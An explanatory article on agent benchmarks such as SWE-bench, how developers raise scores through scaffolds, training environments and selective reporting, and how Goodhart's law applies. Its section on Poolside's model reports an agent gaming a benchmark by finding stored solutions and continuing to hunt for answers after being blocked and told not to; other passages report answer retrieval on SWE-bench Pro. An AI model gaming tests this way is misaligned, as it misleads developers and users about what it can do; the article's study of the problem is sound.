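# Optimising AI Agents for Benchmarks, and How Far the Scores Hold in Real Use

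## Agent benchmarks and what a score claims

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness" in many sources), gives the model instructions, turns its output into commands, runs them and returns the results. Claude Code, a coding product from the AI company Anthropic, is a scaffold. Anyone who tests an agent tests the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold.

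Developers usually announce a new agent with its scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The agent attempts each task, and a grader decides whether it succeeded. Some graders are programs, which run tests on the agent's code or check the state of a database. Others are people, or language models given a list of criteria. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to reject valid solutions that take an unexpected form. Human experts come closest to a user's judgment but cost the most. It also matters whether the grader checks the result or only the agent's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

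Agents are usually scored by pass rate, the share of tasks on which they succeed, and a leaderboard is a public ranking by that rate. A leaderboard can rank whole systems or the models inside them, and the website of SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, does both. Its full leaderboard compares whole systems, including some that make several attempts at a task and review them before submitting one. A separate view runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, which provides only a command line, so differences in score come mostly from the models.

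### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench is a useful example throughout because it is the benchmark that developers of coding agents have used most and researchers have scrutinised most closely. OpenAI, which helped build its best-known version, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The benchmark is built from material on GitHub, a website where programmers develop software in public. Users of a project file "issues" there, which are bug reports or feature requests. A programmer who fixes one submits a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, often with new tests attached. The project's maintainers review the change and merge it if they accept it. Each merged request provides a problem, a solution and a way to check the solution.

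To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after the human fix, and discarded cases that would not install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

In each task the agent receives the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the project's code as it stood before the fix. The code averages 438,000 lines. The human solutions edit about 33 of them, so a good part of the work lies in finding the right place. The agent submits its own change to the code, and the grader runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen:

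- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue. Every task has at least one.
- Pass-to-pass tests, also known as regression tests, pass both before and after the human fix. They catch a change that repairs one thing and breaks another. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 additional tests of existing functionality per task.

A task counts as resolved only if all of these tests pass, and nobody reads the code. In one task, from the algebra library SymPy, a function named `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The fail-to-pass test calls the function on that expression and checks the answer. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, but it worked without an agent's tools. A search program picked out some files, and the model wrote its change in one go.

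### From 1,699 problems to 500

Some early failures came from flaws in the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, whose author noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether he was missing something. In the discussion that followed, the programmers decided to phase out the setting. The hidden test therefore checks for a deprecation warning with an exact wording that appears nowhere in the issue, so an agent could fix the reported problem sensibly and still fail.

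To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 Python developers review a random sample of 1,699 problems from the original set. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was, and separately on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 on either question was enough to remove a problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including those with other defects, 68.3% of the problems were removed.

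About 540 problems passed the review. OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, chose the rest at random, and published the resulting 500 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, had scored 16% on the original benchmark with its best public scaffold. Its best score on the new set was 33.2%. The new set's easier tasks explain some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as you would expect if the reviewers had mostly removed impossible tasks.

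### What 60% means

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asks in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of real open-source issues. Literally, the score means that for 60% of the benchmark's tasks, one model in one scaffold submitted a change that passed the tests attached to the task.

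A score also depends on how the benchmark is run. *SWE-bench Verified*, the documentation from Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, lists the prompt, the tools, a cap on how much text the model may process, and the exclusion of 16 tasks that do not run reliably on the institute's machines. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and limits and re-ran key models, and the same models scored significantly higher.

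Chance also affects scores, and most published scores come from a single attempt at each task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds, at two settings each, ten times over the full 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an announced gain of two or three points can be due to chance.

An average score also doesn't show how consistently an agent solves each task. In one scaffold, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt (pass@1), 76.2% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 49.1% on all five (pass^5). If every task had carried the same independent 63.5% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would have solved only about 10% of them five times in a row (0.635 to the fifth power). It solved far more than that because it nearly always succeeds on some tasks and hardly ever on others.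 Still, on about 27% of tasks, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

Many readers take a 60% score to mean that an agent given ten jobs will do six of them properly. They are thinking of field reliability, which is the share of real tasks in deployment that an agent completes acceptably, and how consistently it does so. Consistency is part of the definition because users rarely have hidden tests to tell good attempts from bad ones.

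*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability further into four parts, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and car-making. These are consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task), robustness (whether it copes with a reworded request or a tool that times out), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much damage it does when it fails). Average accuracy does not determine any of these. An agent that always fails on the same 40% of tasks is easier to work with than one that fails at random 40% of the time, because users can learn which tasks not to give it. A pass rate also counts a badly formatted file and a deleted file equally, as zero.

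### Six sources of a gap

Suppose an agent scores 60% on a benchmark but completes 35% of the tasks its users give it. At least six things could account for the 25-point gap.

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. SWE-bench is exposed to this because it was built from issues and fixes that were already on a public website, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reproduced parts of some tasks or their human-written solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the changed line of code when shown only a task's ID.

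In answer retrieval, the agent finds the published fix during the test, on the web or in the project's stored history, and copies it, so it need not have memorised the fix beforehand. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in its strongest setting, scored 87.1% on the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro in the standard setup and 73.0% when it could not access the published fixes.

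Repeated testing can inflate a score even without a leak. When a developer tries many versions of an agent on the same tasks and keeps the one with the highest score, part of its lead is luck. The ten runs of Devstral-2 ranged from 61.8% to 65.0%. A developer who mistook them for ten different versions and reported the best would have claimed a score 1.5 points above the average, although the agent had not improved. Statisticians call the general problem adaptive overfitting. Developers use earlier results on a test to choose the next system they try on it, so the test gradually stops being an independent measure.

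Benchmark-specific tuning means changing the training or scaffold in ways that help more on tasks like the benchmark's than on other work, without using the benchmark's answers. It is hard to detect from outside. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a suggestive case. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for one of its models in the Agentless scaffold, but the same model reached 33% with Epoch AI's tools. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* likewise found that OpenAI's models did better in OpenAI's own scaffold than in a bare command line, by 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the later GPT-5.4. Neither comparison proves benchmark-specific tuning, because a scaffold that suits the model may help just as much in real work. Many customers also use the developer's scaffold anyway.

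A grader may also apply a different standard from the people who would use the work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a pull request are meant to validate one specific change, not to define a correct solution in general. Tests can accept code that maintainers would refuse, which was about half of the passing code in METR's comparison. They can also reject code that works, which makes the score lower than the agent deserves. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem under any other name fails.

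SWE-bench Verified also covers a narrow mix of tasks. Brand and Denain found that 87% are bug fixes and that, by the reviewers' estimates, about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half come from the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI's reviewers also removed tasks with vague descriptions, which made the test fairer but less typical of real work. Programmers at companies work on private code that no model was trained on, often from ambiguous requests, and some of their work is design.

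Nobody has measured all six of these parts for one agent, and they would not add up neatly because they interact. OpenAI describes a Django task whose tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. Its model GPT-5.2 solved the task, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's later releases. The faulty tests would have lowered the score, but contamination cancelled their effect. The number of points attributed to contamination therefore depends on whether one repairs the tests first. Tuning also interacts with the mix of tasks. An agent tuned to small Python bug fixes has a smaller gap for a user who mainly needs those fixes.

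The gap between benchmark scores and performance in real use can have causes other than overfitting, which here means that developers have optimised for a test and gained more on it than outside it. Selecting agent versions through repeated testing and tuning them to a specific benchmark are both forms of overfitting. Contamination, where test material gets into the training data, has a similar effect, but it can happen by accident when a developer trains on a large share of the public web. Whether an agent can retrieve the answers during a test depends largely on what the testers leave within its reach. A lenient grader or an unrepresentative set of tasks would open a gap even if the developers had never heard of the benchmark, although training against such a grader may well widen it.

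### Level and trend

When people say benchmark scores overstate real-world performance, they may mean that scores are higher than field reliability at a given time (a gap in level) or that scores are rising faster (a gap in trend). For example, an agent's score might go from 40% to 60% in a year. If its field reliability goes from 20% to 40%, the score is 20 points too high at both dates but measures the year's progress correctly. If field reliability reaches only 30%, half of the apparent progress is missing from real work. The level matters to a buyer deciding whether to trust an agent today, while the trend matters to forecasters and anyone who suspects that developers are increasingly optimising for the benchmarks.

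A gap in trend is harder to establish than a gap in level. Measuring one agent by both standards can reveal a gap in level, but a gap in trend requires measuring several generations of agents by the same standards and comparing two slopes, each with its own error. Across five models released between 2024 and 2025, METR found that the automated grader's pass rate exceeded the rate at which maintainers would have merged the code by 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The pass rate also rose faster, by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference in slopes shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference or with one in the opposite direction.

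A score can understate how much an agent has improved. The best result on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and some of the tasks still unsolved had tests that a correct solution would fail. When an agent is close to the limit set by such tests, it may keep improving at real work while its score hardly rises.

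## How developers raise benchmark scores

A developer building a new agent decides which benchmarks to aim at, builds or buys training tasks, trains the model on them with automatic rewards, and picks one of the versions that training produces. It then chooses the scaffold and the computing budget for the test, and decides which results to publish. Any of these choices can improve the agent, raise its score without improving it, or raise the score by more than the agent improves. To tell which, it helps to ask whether customers using the product as sold, on tasks unlike the benchmark's, would notice a difference.

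### Choosing a target

Developers have commercial reasons to aim at popular benchmarks. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified has become a standard metric in the release of leading models, and a score that customers can compare with a competitor's is easier to advertise than one on an unfamiliar test. Heiner (2026) argues in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* that most customers have neither the time nor the expertise to examine how a benchmark works, so they go by its popularity. "Benchmaxxing" is industry slang for training towards benchmark success in ways that diverge from what users care about. Heiner says that marketing pressure and internal politics can keep a team optimising a score even after human raters have stopped preferring the new versions. He works for Surge, which sells expert human evaluation, so he has an interest in this account, and he offers no internal documents from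 developers.

OpenAI's researchers have made a good case for aiming at a benchmark. In *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a Latent Space podcast interview about the company's decision to drop that benchmark, Olivia Watkins called it one of the field's "North Star" measures of coding. Mia Glaese, a vice-president whose teams build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said a benchmark becomes popular when it measures something important and models get perhaps 20% of it right, so developers have something to improve. When scores are very high, she said, a further 0.1% means little. She thought that by 2026 SWE-bench Verified was starting to measure whether an agent could guess the name of a function.

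The benchmark's history partly supports her. An agent that can't find the faulty file in 438,000 lines of code is of little use to any programmer, so a developer who trains a model to find it also makes the model more useful outside SWE-bench. The benefit shrinks as the remaining points depend more on peculiarities of the test, such as one project's unique wording of an error message.

Glaese also said that she sees a lot of value in benchmarks that companies can compare easily and run fast without human involvement. The same properties make a benchmark easy to train for. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives this as the main reason he lost trust in benchmarks. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes them as "almost by construction verifiable environments". A program that can grade the test can also grade thousands of similar exercises for a model to practise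 on.

### The trade in training environments

A training environment consists of a task, a set of tools and a grader that scores each attempt automatically. In one common kind, the model gets a software project in which some tests fail, and earns a reward if it makes them pass. SWE-bench Verified has the same format. Other environments are imitations of websites or office software, where a model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a copy of Airbnb or build a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel.

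Some developers build these themselves, and others buy them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, counts more than 35 companies that have sprung up to sell them. Older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge sell them too. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for a newsletter hosted by Epoch AI, and collected these prices:

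| What the developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 for complex software engineering |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supply contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Roughly four to five times the non-exclusive price |

SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train and develop ChatGPT Agent. At that price, two hundred copies would cost $4 million.

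Estimates of total spending differ widely. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis from a venture capital firm, puts Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use suppliers at tens of millions of dollars a year. The two figures could both be accurate, because the larger one was a budget under discussion, and Wing adds that the supplier contracts were growing rapidly. Another investor, Zhan, writes in *The RL Environment Land Grab* of leading developers "budgeting billions". None of these figures comes from a developer's published accounts.

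Even $1 billion would be small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company in the trade, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Most tasks cost less than that to buy, so training on a cheap task with a bad grader can waste more money than the task itself cost.

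This helps explain why buyers want tasks that resist "reward hacking", which means earning the reward without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this requirement most often. One said that a high reward must mean the model had solved the task, and a seller said that ensuring this takes many rounds of checking. Buyers also want tasks of varied difficulty that draw on common skills, written by people who know how customers use the tools. Sellers find it hard to maintain this quality as they expand. They can find experts, but they struggle to manage them and to check that contractors aren't handing the work to a language model.

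Prime Intellect pays outside programmers to build training environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. One interviewee thought the best people to write training tasks were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes hiring experts to build both tests and training environments for the leading developers. A model can therefore learn a benchmark's format and its authors' habits without being trained on any of its tasks.

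But buyers also want things that no coding benchmark rewards. One seller told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving beyond tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, towards ones where the agent uses an issue tracker and a code editor as an employed programmer would. Demand was growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One interviewee thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking. A seller said mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, which would matter less to a developer that wanted only impressive scores.

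### What insiders say

The best-known statement that tests guide training comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. He made it in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever began with the puzzle of why models that do well on hard tests can introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

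Sutskever offered two possible explanations. One was that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. The other was that researchers "inadvertently" choose training that would help on the tests, because they want the results to look great at release. In the first stage of training, a model learns from as much text as its developer can gather, so nobody has to think hard about what to include. For reinforcement learning, however, researchers have to choose among endless possible environments.

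Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the second practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said today's models resemble the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train the models on all of them.

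Karpathy writes that teams at AI developers "inevitably" build training environments with tasks similar to those in benchmarks, and that "training on the test set is a new art form". Because the tasks are not copies, a search for test questions in the training data would find nothing.

Neither man names a company, a benchmark or a training run. Sutskever prefaces part of his account with "from what I hear", and says only that the practice could explain a lot of the gap between performance on tests and in real use. Their remarks are good evidence that well-placed people consider training towards tests normal, but not of how many points it adds to scores.

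Sutskever says that training inspired by tests could account for the gap if models also generalise poorly. If practice on bug fixes made a model a better programmer in general, it would hardly matter that a benchmark had inspired the exercises. Buying 1,000 coding tasks may therefore improve a model generally or only tune it to a benchmark, depending on how far the skill carries over. To address this, Patel suggested that developers could train on a wider range of work or look for methods that let a model learn more from each environment.

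### What an automatic reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task many times, and a grader scores each attempt, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a widely used method called GRPO, the training program compares each attempt's score with the average for that task. If two of 64 attempts succeed, the average is about 0.03, so each success scores about 0.97 above it and each failure about 0.03 below it. The program then adjusts the model to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. If all 64 attempts fail or all succeed, the scores don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them.

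This is why buyers of environments care so much about difficulty. Several told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the true pass rate is 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 73% in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98^64) and about 92% in 128. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the impossible ones become learnable as the model improves. The same interviewee suggested discarding tasks once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts.

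In the simplest form of this method, as Sutskever explains to Patel, the final score is the training signal for every action in the attempt. If an agent passes after a careful diagnosis and one pointless edit, training reinforces both, and it also reinforces clumsy code that passes the tests. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while some involve better engineering decisions, and an ordinary test suite can't give those a higher score.

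Karpathy takes a more favourable view of the method. He attributes most of the progress of 2025 to it, and says that developers can run it for much longer than earlier kinds of fine-tuning because the rewards are objective and "non-gameable". Barber and Denain's interviewees would dispute that the rewards are non-gameable, since gaming was their chief worry. Zhan goes further and says that environments made by people are inherently gameable, though he was arguing for start-ups that learn from physical experiments instead. They may disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. The answer to a mathematics problem is hard to fake, whereas an agent with a command line and a web connection has many more ways to fake a passing result.

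### A jump of 20 points over a weekend

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. They score these on benchmarks to track progress and to decide which copy to develop further or release. Choosing by results on a broad range of work probably gives them a better agent, but choosing by a single benchmark also favours checkpoints that scored well by luck or learned a shortcut that works on that benchmark.

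Poolside, a company that trains coding models, came across such a shortcut in 2026 while training its model Laguna M.1. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro "leapt 20%" over a weekend, to about 64%. If that means percentage points, it had started near 44%. The new score would have put the model first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger and more mature models.

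The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and a real improvement in programming should have raised several scores at once. They examined what the agent had done and saw that it had found existing solutions in the test environment. They blocked access to those solutions, but when they read more of the agent's records, they found it looking for answers in other places that were harder to block. They also found similar behaviour in other companies' agents.

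Comparison with other benchmarks worked here because the gain was large and confined to one test. It would have missed a shortcut that raised scores equally on all of them. The team later had to read the records to discover that agents were searching for solutions on several benchmarks.

Poolside told the agent not to use solutions it found online or elsewhere in the project. In early tests on this checkpoint, the behaviour became less frequent but did not stop. The team still thought the instruction was worth having, because it is fairer to penalise an agent for breaking a stated rule. They also began building language-model judges to flag known forms of cheating, and combined these with regular human review because the judges may miss new ones.

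Adams and colleagues concluded that a reward based only on the outcome is no longer enough, and that developers must also consider how the agent reached it. They admit that acceptable and unacceptable methods can be hard to tell apart. On one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent found a published program that had inspired the task and solved a similar problem, but was not a direct copy of the answer. Good programmers routinely look for earlier work in this way, so a developer that penalised every such search would make its agent worse.

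The case also reflects well on developers, because Poolside's staff investigated the score, reported the flaw to the benchmark's makers and published their findings instead of advertising a first place. But the jump was conspicuous, and a shortcut worth one or two points would have looked like ordinary progress.

### Scaffold, effort and attempts

A developer can raise a score without further training by changing the scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold supplies instructions and tools, and determines how long the model may work and what happens when its notes grow too long for it to process. SWE-agent, an early scaffold for coding, showed the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checked its edits for errors. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) reports that SWE-agent gained 10.7 percentage points with the same underlying model, GPT-4 Turbo.

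Newer models' scores still depend on the scaffold. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. These figures are presumably percentage points, since the scores are percentages. They are also maximums, so a typical switch may make less difference.

The Center for AI Safety made a similar comparison on SWE-Bench Pro, whose public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. It ran OpenAI's models both in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and in Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line. It ran Anthropic's models only in Terminus-2. The last column shows the scores the developers announced.

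| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

OpenAI's scaffold added about 4 points to GPT-5.4's score, but 12 to the mini version's and 15 to the nano version's, which agrees with Epoch AI's observation that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. The Center's 4% gap for GPT-5.4 matches the difference in points, so its 25% gap for the older GPT-5 is presumably also in points.

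The choice of scaffold can also change which model ranks first. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures but trails it by 6.2 in the shared scaffold. Some of this difference may be chance, because the same agent's score can vary by several points between runs. The Center also blocked routes to published answers, which may have lowered some results compared with the developers' own tests. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher in this plain scaffold than in Anthropic's announcement, so developers don't always publish the highest score their model can reach.

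Customers who use GPT-5.4 in Codex benefit from Codex's tools, but those who connect the model to other software may get something closer to the Terminus-2 score. Brand and Denain warn that developers optimise their models for some scaffolds more than others, and that a scaffold built specially for SWE-bench Verified may not help on real code. Epoch AI says that evaluators who customise the scaffold for each model risk optimising for the test. It recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to measure how much current agents can do.

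The interface connecting the scaffold to the model also affects scores. Epoch AI cites a report by MiniMax, another Chinese developer, that its model scored 23 percentage points higher through the company's own interface than through the standard one on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user. Customers who used the standard interface were presumably getting a much weaker agent, so fixing the problem for them would improve the product.

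Developers can also use more computing power on each task. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much text they generate while working out what to do. A higher setting often produces better work, but it is slower and costs more. A launch score measured at the highest setting therefore overstates the performance customers get if they keep the default.

Developers can also raise scores by having an agent make several attempts at each task and submitting the best. According to Brand and Denain, a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62.3% to 70.2%, and some scaffolds generate several solutions and choose among them. The gain depends on how well the best attempt is chosen. For Devstral-2, a reviewer that always picked a correct solution when one existed among five attempts would have added 12.7 points, the difference between its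 pass@1 and pass@5. A real reviewer would add less because it has no access to the hidden tests. Brand and Denain advise readers to look for the score from a single attempt, which is closer to what users of tools like Claude Code experience.

### Choosing what to publish

Finally, the developer decides which results to announce and whose scores to put beside its own. In the first days of September 2026, four developers released models and published scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Anthropic reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and Meta 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. These scores may not rank the models reliably because, as Marie points out, they don't come from one controlled experiment, and the developers disclosed only some of their test conditions. The scores span 8 points, less than the largest scaffold effects that Epoch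 AI found on SWE-bench Verified.

Marie traced where the competitors' scores in these announcements came from. Google took its DeepSWE comparisons from a public leaderboard, and it took one score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, from Anthropic's announcement. Meta combined results from its own tests with leaderboard scores and competitors' claims. OpenAI's table contains whole rows of figures that match Anthropic's, and Marie infers that OpenAI copied them.

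He is concerned that models may be treated unequally when developers copy competitors' published results. The new model may get the latest scaffold, the highest reasoning effort and a long search for good settings, while the table shows its competitors with older or lower-effort results. He doesn't object to copying itself. If the test conditions are the same and the source is clear, a competitor's published result may be fairer than a new test in a scaffold that doesn't suit its model.

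The same model can score very differently under different test conditions. On AutomationBench, a test of office work with software tools, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reported 19.6% and Meta 46.7%. Self-promotion can't explain the gap, because Meta reported the higher scores for both of its competitors' models. Marie suspects the companies used different benchmark versions, tools, budgets or scoring. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in both companies' results, although Meta's scores were about 1.9 and 2.4 times Anthropic's, respectively.

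Developers may also leave out part of a test. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. Suppose a model solves 70% of those 477. Its score on the full set could range from 66.8%, if it failed all the missing tasks, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. That range is wider than many of the gains developers announce. Privately testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best result has a larger effect.

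OpenAI gave up a flattering comparison when it withdrew from SWE-bench Verified. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, although Latent Space observed that OpenAI's models were not close to the top of that benchmark at the time and that Google's Gemini 3 did better.

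## Goodhart's law: how a score can rise faster than what it measures

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to raise it. It applies to exam results and crime statistics as much as to benchmarks. Developers try to raise benchmark scores by training towards the benchmark, choosing checkpoints by their scores and adjusting the scaffold. The term "Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms. Some make an agent improve more slowly than its score, while others can make the agent worse as its score rises.

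### From the money supply to exam results

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, proposed the law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks could not control inflation directly, so in the early 1970s many began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and the measures chosen as targets seemed to be the worst affected. Goodhart concluded that a reliable statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it for control.

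In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the law as a throwaway line based on limited observation. He adds that the oil shock and high inflation of the 1970s might have weakened the statistical relationships anyway. Similarly, a benchmark score and real usefulness can diverge for reasons unrelated to developers' efforts.

According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart, who found it independently. Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers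 to questions on the final test. Most people thought this scandalous, but Campbell noted that they disagreed about whether it was acceptable to coach pupils on similar questions from other tests. AI developers face the same two issues with contamination and benchmark-specific tuning.

The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper *‘Improving ratings’*, about the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that she was discussing examination performance. Her version is more absolute than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. Taken literally, it would make every popular benchmark useless, which Goodhart never claimed.

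### Picking the winner also picks its luck

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional Goodhart is the simplest and requires no cheating. Picking the highest score selects partly for real quality and partly for errors in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

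Suppose a developer tests many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score. Let V be a version's true success rate minus the average true success rate of all the versions, and let E be the error in its measured score. The developer sees only S = V + E. Assume that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero.

To estimate V from S, look for a fraction k such that the remainder, V − kS, has no correlation with S. The covariance of V with S is var(V), because E is independent of V, and the variance of S is var(V) + var(E). The covariance of the remainder with S is therefore var(V) − k(var(V) + var(E)). This is zero when k = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)). With normal variables like these, zero correlation means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. It follows that:

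expected V, given S = s, is s × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

The ten runs of Devstral-2 described earlier spanned 3.2 points, about what you would expect if chance error had a standard deviation of 1 point. The table uses 1 point for E and shows what to expect from a version that scores 3 points above average.

| Standard deviation of true ability | Share of the lead that is real | Expected true lead |
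|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 80% | 2.4 points |
| 1 point | 50% | 1.5 points |
| 0.5 points | 20% | 0.6 points |

If a developer chooses among versions that hardly differ, such as checkpoints from the last days of a training run, most of the winner's lead is luck. The expected true value still rises with the score, and if all the scores are equally noisy, the highest-scoring version is still the best choice. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect of luck cannot be avoided, whereas *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. Both are right, because a developer can't avoid picking lucky versions but can discount their scores with the formula.

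The error can also be systematic. An agent that is good at guessing the function names that hidden tests expect will get a higher S without a higher V, and unlike luck, this advantage persists when the developer runs the test again.

The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in true value, the highest scores can go with lower true value. For example, 1,000 versions of an agent might have true abilities with a standard deviation of 2 points, and scores with no chance error. If ten of them, no better than the rest on average, gain 20 points from a shortcut, they will take the top ten places. A developer who picks the top score will then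 get an agent about 3 points better than average, while the best of all 1,000 would be about 6.5 points better.

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so the mathematics of unlimited errors doesn't fit them exactly, but Poolside's 20-point jump over a weekend shows that one shortcut can raise a score far more than ordinary chance would. The assumption that errors are independent of ability is also doubtful, since a more capable agent may be better at finding shortcuts. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) presents a version of the theory without that assumption.

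### When the relationship itself changes

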